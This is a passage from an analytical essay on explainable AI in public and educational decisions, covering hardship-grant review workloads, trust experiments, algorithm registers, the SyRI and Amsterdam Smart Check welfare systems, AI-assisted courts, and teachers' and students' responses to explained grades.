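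The fourth premise is well supported, though a recipient rarely lacks all four things. The tutor may have the authority to dismiss a flag but no time to investigate it. The student has a strong reason to investigate but sees only her own case. In the *JAMA* experiment, even trained clinicians with relevant test results mostly failed to correct for a biased model.

The 2026 amendments also weaken one protection against a lack of skill. The original AI Act required organisations to ensure, as far as possible, that staff using AI knew enough about it. Organisations now only have to "support the development" of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. An institution can therefore comply with this duty even if it gives an explanation to someone who can't evaluate it.

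### Forty cases in 400 minutes

Lack of time is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose a university uses AI to flag suspicious claims for hardship grants. A student finance officer has 400 minutes to review 40 flagged claims, and each flag comes with an explanation. Checking a claim fully, by reading the file and contacting the student if necessary, takes 25 minutes.

If reading explanations takes no time, the officer can check 16 of the 40 claims in 400 minutes, at 25 minutes each, and has to decide the other 24 on the explanation alone. If each explanation takes two minutes to read, she spends 80 minutes reading and has 320 left. That is enough for 12 full checks, which leaves 28 claims unchecked.

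An explanation could still help her choose which claims to check. Suppose that eight of the 40 flags are wrong, that a full check always reveals this, and that she accepts every flag she doesn't check. Ignoring reading time, the results depend on how she chooses her 16 claims:

| How well the explanations guide her | Wrong flags found, on average | Students wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, so her choice is random | 3.2 | 4.8 |
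| She is twice as likely to check a wrong flag as a right one | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| She checks every wrong flag | 8 | 0 |

Explanations are valuable if they help her find the doubtful claims, even though she can't check everything. If they only make the flags sound convincing, she does no better than chance, and the university can still claim that an officer reviewed all 40. She might do worse than chance if the mistaken flags have the most convincing explanations.

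The officer would need 1,000 minutes to check every claim, so the university would have to employ two and a half officers instead of one. It could also test the system before using it. Checking 100 past flags at 25 minutes each would take 2,500 minutes, or just over six of the officer's working days. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 13% and 29%. The university could then look for patterns among the errors, such as students whose parents live abroad. The officer can't easily discover the error rate or these patterns by reading one explanation at a time.

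The workload might also affect the students' legal rights. If the officer decides 24 claims from the AI's output and explanation alone, a student could argue that the officer draws so strongly on the output that the AI is effectively making the decision. No ruling discussed here settles whether that argument applies to an institution's own staff. But if a court accepted it, the student could use the GDPR to demand an explanation and contest the refusal, even though the officer signed it.

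From December 2027, students might also have an argument under Article 26 if the system counts as high-risk. An officer with 10 minutes for a 25-minute check arguably lacks the "necessary support", although the article doesn't mention time.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of explanations can answer that people can't appeal a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without explanations, people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, and the organisations behind them may escape scrutiny. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) similarly says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

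American credit reports provide some evidence for this. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports. About one in five had a mistake that a credit reporting agency corrected after they disputed it. This suggests that people can find real errors when they can see their own records and the agency has to investigate.

But the researchers helped the participants go through their reports, and the participants were checking facts they knew, such as whether they had paid a bill. Checking such facts is much easier than disputing a model's prediction.

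Another reply is that a duty to give reasons puts a burden on the institution. Dun & Bradstreet Austria has to find out what its system did and explain it, and CK can complain about a misleading explanation without first proving that she is creditworthy. An American lender that can't identify the actual reasons for a refusal can't write a lawful notice. These duties could discourage companies from using models they don't understand.

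That reply works better against an institution that gives vague or false reasons than against one that gives true reasons for a bad decision. A lender that truthfully cites "age of automobile" has met its duty to explain, even if the age of an applicant's car is a poor predictor of repayment.

Explanations also don't cause the shortage of time. If the university removed them, the officer would still have 400 minutes and 24 unchecked claims, and the students would know less about why it had refused them. So the argument is a poor reason to stop explaining decisions, but a much better reason not to accept explanations in place of testing the system or employing enough staff. The laws that best avoid this problem also require the institution to do some of the checking, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act does after a dispute.

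### Who feels responsible

The argument assumes that responsibility moves from the institution to the person reading the explanation. An experiment in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that readers might pass some of that responsibility on to the AI.

In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their mind. About half also saw SHAP scores. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and didn't tell participants how they were doing. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

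The researchers propose that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, so people trust its competence more and give it more of the responsibility. People then more often abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The correlations below concern the responsibility part of this account.

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Seeing explanations and finding the AI transparent | 0.23 |
| Finding the AI transparent and holding it responsible | 0.63 |
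| Holding the AI responsible and switching from right to wrong answers | 0.32 |
| Seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible | 0.10 |

The first three rows fit the researchers' account, but the last is the most direct test of whether explanations shift responsibility. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the two middle correlations could have other causes. For example, people who like AI may rate it as both transparent and responsible. People who saw explanations also didn't switch to wrong answers significantly more often than people who saw none.

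The questions mostly measured how much participants thought the AI had contributed. One was whether the AI "should get credit" for most of what they had accomplished. Someone could agree that it should and still accept the blame for a mistake. The task also had low stakes, so the result may not apply to an officer who has to tell a student she won't get a grant.

The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explanations make people feel less responsible. It does show why "responsibility" needs dividing into at least three kinds:

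| Kind of responsibility | Question | Grant example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Who must answer for the decision in law? | Mainly the university |
| Practical | Who could have found the error? | The officer in up to 16 cases, and the university or developer through testing |
| Felt | Who thinks that checking is their job? | Possibly the officer, but she may leave it to the AI |

An explanation doesn't transfer the university's legal duties to the officer. The GDPR and the AI Act both place these duties on organisations, and Matschak and colleagues note that the law does not recognise AI as able to bear legal responsibility. But the university could discipline the officer or blame her in public, as Elish warns.

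If officers do leave responsibility to the AI, the burden-shifting argument needs correcting, because the officer may never feel the burden critics say she has received. The university assumes she is checking, she assumes the AI has done most of the work, and nobody looks for the errors. That would be worse for the student than having an overworked officer who at least knew that 24 claims needed more attention.

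Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify any change of mind after seeing an explanation. They didn't test either idea. A reminder might make the officer more careful with the claims she can check, but it wouldn't give her time to check the other 24, and it could make it easier to blame her for them.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, government agencies should have to show that its use is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject their case. The university could apply the same standard by testing its officers on past claims with known outcomes, with 10 minutes for each. If the officers missed most of the wrong flags, the university would have to hire more staff, flag fewer claims or stop using the system.

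## Explained decisions by public authorities

Green's proposal would make an agency defend its algorithm in public before using it. An agency that already uses one can publish the algorithm, or at least a description of it, which researchers in public administration call accessibility. It can also tell each person why it reached the decision in their case, which those researchers call explainability. Both kinds of openness matter more in government than in most businesses, because a benefit claimant who distrusts her welfare office can't take her claim to another one.

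### Publishing the algorithm or giving reasons

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested which kind of openness makes people trust an automated decision. The experiments used two imagined cases: an authority refusing a visa, where officials have little discretion (room for their own judgement), and an authority suspecting someone of welfare fraud, where they have much more.

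Giving reasons affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. Openness about the algorithm also somewhat raised trust in the human official. But the effects differed between the two cases, so an authority can't assume that what works for visas will work for fraud investigations.

*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research in China. Giving reasons again raised trust, but publishing the algorithm also mattered, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The finding that reasons raise trust has therefore held up in two very different countries, while the value of publishing the algorithm is less settled.

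Most people may well care more about the reasons for a decision than about how the software works. Someone whose visa application has failed can act on "your bank statements cover only two months", but can do very little with a technical description of the software. People who never receive a decision themselves, such as journalists and regulators, may need that description more.

### Algorithm registers

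The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it relied on a risk-scoring algorithm. The government now runs a national Algorithm Register, where authorities describe the algorithms they use, what they are for and what safeguards apply. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (April 2026) reported that more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 algorithms, an average of fewer than three each. The government was aiming for 1,600 by the end of the year.

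For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who produce register entries or are meant to use them, and analysed 33 policy documents. Public organisations disclosed information selectively, and neither regulators nor campaign groups found the registers useful yet. But she suggests that having to describe an algorithm in public may make its owners inside the organisation more careful with it. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, which summarises her doctoral thesis, calls this a disciplinary function and says that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes when they have to reveal them.

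That benefit depends on an organisation listing even the algorithms it is reluctant to disclose. The Dutch data protection authority called for government bodies to be required to register their algorithms in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). More than a year later, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that entries were still incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were being overlooked. Those may be the hardest to describe, because a council can publish only what its supplier will tell it.

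Some secrecy is easier to justify. According to Digital Government, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because full details could undermine its oversight. A company that knew exactly what triggers an investigation could avoid the trigger and keep breaking the rules. The same argument was much less successful in a court case about welfare fraud, described below.

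Even a complete register contains no information about individual cases. A claimant could learn from it that her council scores applications for risk, but not what her own score was.

### When the police advise against reporting a crime

The Dutch police have an online tool that helps people decide whether to report fraud, such as a purchase from a fake web shop. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with a mock version of this tool. Every participant saw the same recommendation and then decided whether to file a report.

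In the first experiment, some of the 717 participants saw a procedural explanation of how the system works, some saw the reasons for the specific recommendation, and some saw both. Each raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested a directive explanation, which sets out what people can do to get the outcome they want. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an early summary of the experiments, described the directive explanation's effect on trust as limited but real.

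Accounts differ on whether the type of explanation mattered. The early summary reports that it made little difference in the first experiment. But in Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, Nieuwenhuizen says that specific reasons had a substantial effect on trust and a procedural explanation only a small one. The published paper suggests that people may trust the advice more when they see the government trying to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. If so, the experiments resemble the diet app study, in which empty explanations worked almost as well as real ones.

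The police acted on the research, and Nieuwenhuizen rewrote every message in which the tool advises someone not to report so that it gives a reason, such as that the police system lists the shop as trustworthy or that the customer hasn't waited long enough for a delivery. Before the change, 72% of people who received this advice filed a report anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of those given specific reasons did so.

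The 72% comes from real users, many of whom had presumably lost money, and the 9.4% from survey participants imagining that they had, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison. Still, a fall of even half that size would matter to anyone who received the wrong advice. Suppose the tool tells 100 people not to report, and ten of them are victims of fraud. If victims respond like everyone else, about seven of the ten would report at the old rate and only about one at the experimental rate.

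A specific reason lets some of those victims check the advice. A woman who reads that she hasn't waited long enough can check her order date and report the shop anyway. If she is told instead that the police consider the shop trustworthy, she can't check that, and a shop that has only just started cheating its customers may still have a clean record. Because all the participants saw the same recommendation, the experiments can't show whether explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The police could find out by following up a sample of people who accepted the advice and counting how many never received their goods.

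### Court rulings and the intention to appeal

Courts already use AI for some of their work. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions that courts in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia use it in sentencing, and that a German court uses it to prepare template text for judgments on air passengers' claims. People who lose a case have more reason than most to question how the court reached its decision.

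ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with AI assistance. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

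On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60, which is still below the middle of the scale. The intention to appeal fell too:

| Explanation | Average intention to appeal, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

The second row is more revealing because a description of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as reasons specific to the ruling. That description is the same for everybody and doesn't help a person judge whether the court got her case right. The researchers think explanations make people feel the process is fair, and the feeling of being treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court could therefore discourage appeals by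 explaining its software politely, even if the software were poor.

The cases were imagined, and a real appeal also depends on money, deadlines and legal advice. A person in a real dispute would know facts that could contradict the court's reasons. Participants had only the scenario, so they had little basis for deciding whether an appeal was justified.

### Whether fewer appeals are an improvement

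The press release presents higher trust as good for the courts' perceived legitimacy. Fewer appeals can also be beneficial, since appeals cost money and take months, and someone who understands why she lost may avoid a hopeless one. Whether a fall in appeals is good depends on which appeals people stop filing.

Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of those rulings are wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. Without explanations, half of the losers appeal. With explanations, the number of appeals falls from 500 to 400, but those 400 could include different mixes of correct and wrong rulings.

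| | No explanations | Everyone is less likely to appeal | People get better at recognising errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against sound rulings | 450 | 360 | 320 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| **All appeals** | **500** | **400** | **400** |
| Wrong rulings left standing | 50 | 60 | 20 |

A court that counted only its appeals would see the same improvement in both of the last two columns, but in the first of these, ten more people lose cases they should have won. The Dublin results fit either pattern. A general description of how the AI works seems more likely to produce the first, because it gives nobody a way to recognise an error.

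AI-assisted rulings may well contain errors worth appealing. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, which found that language models acting as judges could be talked into a verdict, "sometimes to a striking degree". Human judges are open to persuasion too, which is why parties have advocates. But a model swayed by a well-written argument for the weaker side could also write a fluent explanation of why that side won.

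Appeals have purposes besides correcting errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, examine the purpose of contesting a decision under several theories of fair procedure. On a utilitarian view, contesting a decision matters because it leads to better outcomes, while on a view based on dignity, people should be able to answer a decision about themselves even if they are unlikely to change it. A court that used explanations to make people feel respected, but made them less inclined to respond, would fit badly with the dignity-based view.

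One remedy is to tell people how to appeal when giving them the reasons for a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that the same AI interface could tell benefit claimants what further evidence would strengthen their case, which steps to take and by when. This would mostly help people who can't afford a lawyer. The paper acknowledges that such information is hard to separate from legal advice, and would stop the system from recommending whether to appeal. In defence of machines, it fairly points out that courts can require an agency's written reasons to be its real ones, but nobody can check what an official was actually thinking.

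### Officials and advice they already agree with

An official usually reads the AI's advice and decides what to do with it before a decision reaches the public. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, studied how police officers do this. About 400 Dutch officers received an online survey, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to intercept them.

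Interviews had shown which location most officers would favour from experience. They knew, for example, that cash machine robbers usually get away by motorway in a fast car. The AI recommended either the location that fitted this experience or the other one, with or without a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7 and chose a location.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
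|---|---|---|
| Advice went against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched what officers usually think, and those who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. The estimated gain was 0.13 points, but plausible values ranged from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.40, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit.

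Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the advice that confirms what they already thought. This overstates their results, because average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even when the advice went against the officers' experience. It is also unclear how much the AI changed anyone's mind. The original design had a group that received no recommendation, which could have helped to answer this, but the researchers left that group out because it didn't test any of their planned hypotheses.

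The explanations also gave very little information. For the location near the motorway, officers read that robbery suspects often flee that way, which they already knew. An explanation with new information, such as that witnesses had seen the car turn off towards the town, might have had more effect.

If officers do favour advice they already agree with, they may reject a strange recommendation but are unlikely to catch one that repeats their own prejudice. An AI that has learned from past policing is especially likely to make such a recommendation. Carefully correcting the AI may not help much, since officers could dismiss its advice whenever it contradicts them.

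Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in the next experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is hopeful, but it leaves open how long such alertness lasts.

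Two other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to fix the problem. In *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020), which studied government decisions, even experienced participants missed some of an algorithm's mistakes. The researchers concluded that being able to understand and trace a decision was not enough to prevent wrong ones. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a crime-prediction system on retired police officers and members of the public. Combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no format helped people trust the system only when they should.

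Senior officials may also overestimate how much transparency reassures other people, including the families their decisions affect. In *Algorithmic governance* (2025), researchers in Finland presented automated decisions in child protection to 842 top-level administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Both groups considered the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human had discretion over the outcome, but the effects were larger among the administrators.

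### SyRI, a system nobody outside could check

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits and taxes. It combined personal data from many public agencies and used a risk model to pick out people for investigation. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) describes how SyRI marked entire neighbourhoods as potentially fraudulent and could react to combinations such as low incomes and expensive cars.

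Civil rights organisations took the state to court over SyRI. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind the system violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, and that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough.

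The state had refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also told the court that the system was fairly simple and did not use self-learning methods. The judges had no way to confirm this, since they hadn't seen the model either. The law also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them, so someone who had been flagged might never know there was anything to dispute.

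Better explanations could have fixed part of this. The state worried about people gaming the system, but it could have shown the model to the court or an independent inspector in confidence. It could also have told flagged people which of their records had raised suspicion. A person could then have pointed out, for example, that the expensive car in her records belonged to her employer.

Explanations could not have narrowed SyRI's reach. It could search the data of people whom nobody had a particular reason to suspect, and the court was also concerned about how much data the law let agencies combine. A letter saying "we searched your records because you live in this neighbourhood" would have been clear and honest, but it would have made many recipients angrier.

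### Smart Check, a model built to be explained

Amsterdam tried to avoid SyRI's mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to identify which welfare applications needed investigating. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

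The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. In its basic form, the model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Each $x$ is one fact about the applicant, and each $f$ is a curve that converts it into points for or against an investigation. $\beta_0$ is everyone's starting score. Anyone with access to the model can plot a curve, such as the one for assets, and read off how many points a given amount adds.

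Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of previous addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city also consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it on real applications.

Those tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the past cases used to train it, and the gap nearly closed. In 2023, the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and Amsterdam dropped it.

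Readable rules did not prevent any of this. A caseworker who studied all 15 of the model's curves would have found none for gender or nationality. The unequal treatment came from how the permitted features were distributed among applicants. The city discovered it by counting the applicants wrongly flagged in each group, as Edwards and Veale's argument predicts.

Yet the project is also one of the better arguments for openness. The city compared its model with its own caseworkers, ended the project when the model did no better, and let journalists examine what had happened. If explanations shift the burden of finding errors onto the people they concern, Amsterdam took much of that burden back by testing the system itself, so applicants didn't have to appeal one by one before somebody noticed a pattern.

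### Explaining a decision people disagree with

The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, opposed Smart Check from an early stage because its members objected to scoring applicants for risk at all. Explaining how the model calculated the scores did not address that objection, and better results would not have done so either.

De Bruijn and colleagues argue that this is common in government. Many public problems are "wicked", meaning the facts are ambiguous and people disagree on the standards for judging a solution. A correct explanation may then still not seem objective, because it rests on choices that some readers reject. Experts also have to simplify an algorithm to explain it, and opponents can dispute the omissions.

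Suppose that a welfare office can set its model to one of two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants investigated | 100 | 50 |
| Incorrect claims found | 20 | 15 |
| Blameless people investigated | 80 | 35 |

The lower threshold finds five more incorrect claims by investigating 45 more blameless people. Even if the office explains these figures perfectly, a taxpayers' group and a claimants' union will still draw opposite conclusions from them. The model does not determine how many blameless people the office should investigate to find one more incorrect claim.

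Another of de Bruijn and colleagues' examples is a British system that sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed. Caseworkers still made the final decision, but critics said the sorting amounted to "speedy boarding for white people". Telling an applicant that her nationality had slowed her application would have been a clear explanation, but it would also have proved the critics' point. The British government abandoned the system in August 2020 after campaigners went to court.

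The argument has two weaknesses. De Bruijn and colleagues chose their three cases as examples of failure, so the cases can't show how often the public rejects a good explanation. SyRI also doesn't test the claim well. They say the state could have explained how the system worked, at least up to a point, and that society contested it anyway. But the state kept the model secret, so nobody knows how people would have reacted to a full account. Smart Check is better evidence, because Amsterdam did explain what it was doing and the Participation Council still objected.

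They recommend that governments develop such decisions together with the people affected, use several competing algorithms that reflect different values, and draw on professionals' experience. Competing algorithms could be particularly useful to the welfare office, because its councillors would see that the threshold is a choice and have to defend the one they picked. Amsterdam's experience suggests that consulting the public is harder than it sounds. The city consulted the people its model would assess, but ran the pilot even though they said they didn't want it.

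## Explained AI in schools and universities

Students, like benefit claimants, have little choice of provider. A student can't take her essay to another university for a second mark, and a 13-year-old can't pick a different maths teacher. Schools and universities use AI to grade work, sort applicants, predict who will drop out and recommend exercises. Teachers and students need different things from an explanation in each case.

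| AI output | What the teacher or university has to decide | What the student may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Whether to confirm or change it | How to do better, or whether the system missed something |
| Admissions score | Whether to offer a place | Whether her record is correct |
| Dropout warning | Whether to step in | Why her tutor has called her in |
| Recommended exercise | Whether to assign it | What it will help her practise |

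A wrong grade can lose someone a university place, which is more serious than an evening wasted on a badly chosen exercise. The EU's AI Act lists grading and admissions systems as high-risk.

A teacher needs an AI system's explanation before she acts on its output, in a form she can compare with what she knows about the student. Students usually get the explanation afterwards. They may want to learn from a grade they accept or contest one they don't, and the same explanation may not serve both purposes. For example, "Add two references to your main claim" could improve a student's next essay, but it assumes that the mark for the current one was right.

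### Explanations in a teacher's own terms

*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of explaining an AI's recommendations to 41 working chemistry teachers. Some explanations were "data-driven" and others "domain-driven", meaning they used the terms of the subject. Teachers understood the domain-driven explanations better. Better understanding was associated with more trust in the system and more willingness to accept its recommendations.

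An earlier study, *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron, 2024), gives an example of an explanation in subject terms. Software grouped high-school students who had similar patterns of right and wrong answers to 13 questions on stoichiometry, the calculation of how much of each substance takes part in a reaction. It found four groups, so that a teacher could give each one different work.

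The sorting method doesn't show why it places a student in a particular group, so the researchers trained a second model to predict each student's group from her answers and used SHAP to find which questions most affected the prediction. A chemistry teacher can read question 9 and see what skill it requires without knowing statistics. But the second model matched the sorting method's placement for only about 92% of new students, so it can't explain the placement of the other 8%.

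The list of questions can also mislead. For two of the four groups, the same four questions mattered most. In one group, more than 70% of students answered each of them correctly, while in the other, fewer than half answered three of the four correctly. A teacher who saw only the ranking might give both groups the same lesson. The software's dashboard prevents this by colouring each question green, yellow or red based only on how many of the group got it right.

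Explanations in subject terms probably work better because a teacher can check them. She can open question 9, read a student's answer and decide whether the student has misunderstood the topic or made a slip.

The 2025 results don't show that teachers chose better exercises. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues also found that teachers' views on teaching, and the prospect of less work, affected whether they would adopt such tools. A teacher who wants strong and weak students to work together may reject the four groups however well the software explains them. A teacher who mainly wants to save time has a reason to skip the explanation.

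Teachers don't always defer to AI, though. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) cites an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues with an AI that wrote the incorrect answer options for multiple-choice questions. When the AI wrote poor options, teachers preferred to rely on their own expertise rather than its explanations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

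Our tutor might use her own expertise more if she had to judge each student's record before seeing the system's prediction. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to stop and think reduced overreliance, and this was one of the designs they tested.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tried it on much the same dropout task as in their earlier study of skimming, again with 15 records of Portuguese students and an AI that was wrong about four of them. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and decided which students were on track to graduate and which needed extra support. Their answers did not affect the real students.

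About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and the rest gave their own answer first and could then change it. In each group, about half also saw an explanation listing the three facts that best fitted the prediction.

People who decided before seeing the AI's advice accepted its wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw the advice from the start. Spillner and colleagues found this surprising, since participants who didn't care much about the task could have kept their first answer. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a record were more open to the AI's prediction.

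Another possibility is that some people had made the same mistake as the AI. A tutor who has just written "on track" and then sees the same answer from the system has little reason to look again.

The effect of explanations on trust depended on the order. The table gives average reported trust on a five-point scale.

| | Saw the advice at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
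| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations raised self-reported trust by 0.14 points among people who made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and lowered it by 0.16 among people who saw the advice from the start. Both changes were small, and explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions. But the pattern could help explain why earlier experiments had mixed results on whether explanations raise trust, since only some of them had people answer first.

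A university that relied on a staff survey would choose the order of work in the bottom-right cell, where trust was highest. That order also led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

In general, reported trust was a poor predictor of how often people followed the AI. The correlation was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation. People who said they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less than others did, but followed it just as often.

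The experiment tests the order of work better than it tests explanations. The researchers simulated the AI, and each explanation listed facts in favour of the prediction, right or wrong, so no explanation could have exposed a systematic fault.

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two orders on 59 trainee teachers, who predicted pupils' final grades with an AI's help. Deciding first made no significant difference to their errors or their trust in the AI, but it left them less confident in their answers. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but neither education study supports making tutors decide first as a safeguard. A university that wants to try it should count how many of the AI's errors tutors accept under each arrangement.

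### Teachers who leave a harsh mark alone

Teachers may not fully correct a wrong mark even when they have everything they need to do so. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The work contained five answers, and a list showed the teacher which were right. Some teachers reviewed work with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others reviewed work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI.

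The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark, on average.

| | "A colleague gave this mark" | "An AI gave this mark" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with a colleague's mark, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

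Goulas and colleagues did not test explanations, but they gave teachers a list of right and wrong answers, which was more useful for finding the fair mark than feature scores would be. The teachers still corrected only part of the error under both labels. The study was a short survey about an imaginary student. A teacher marking her own class might take more care, but she would also have less time and no such list.

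In comments at the end of the survey, some teachers mentioned circumstances that a grading system might not have information about, such as illness or learning difficulties. One asked whether AI could make allowances for a student who had missed lessons because her teacher was away.

### How students respond to an explained grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) found an early sign that more explanation is not always better. It studied an online course in which learners marked each other's essays. A statistical procedure then adjusted the marks, because some learners mark more harshly or less accurately than others.

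An incident in a large university class inspired the research. Students complained that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others, and the instructor calmed them by promising to adjust the marks statistically. When the instructor showed them their original and adjusted marks, they became upset again.

In the experiment, 103 learners received their grades with one of three amounts of information. They then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given her own essay.

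| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| The grade and how the adjustment worked | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| The same, plus each peer's mark and the adjustments | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system about as much as everyone else when they read how the adjustment worked. When they also saw the individual marks, the gap in trust returned. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers confused them or turned their attention from the fair procedure back to the disappointing result.

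The groups averaged about 17 people each, so the exact scores are unreliable. The gap narrowed partly because trust was lower among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, although that difference was not significant.

The middle version increased trust the most but gave a disappointed learner nothing to dispute. Learners read that the procedure corrected for harsh markers, but a learner couldn't see whether it had corrected her own grade. Only the fullest version would have let her see, for example, that four classmates had marked her highly and a fifth had given her almost nothing. The experiment didn't check whether the grades were right, so the lower trust with that version may have been mistaken or sensible.

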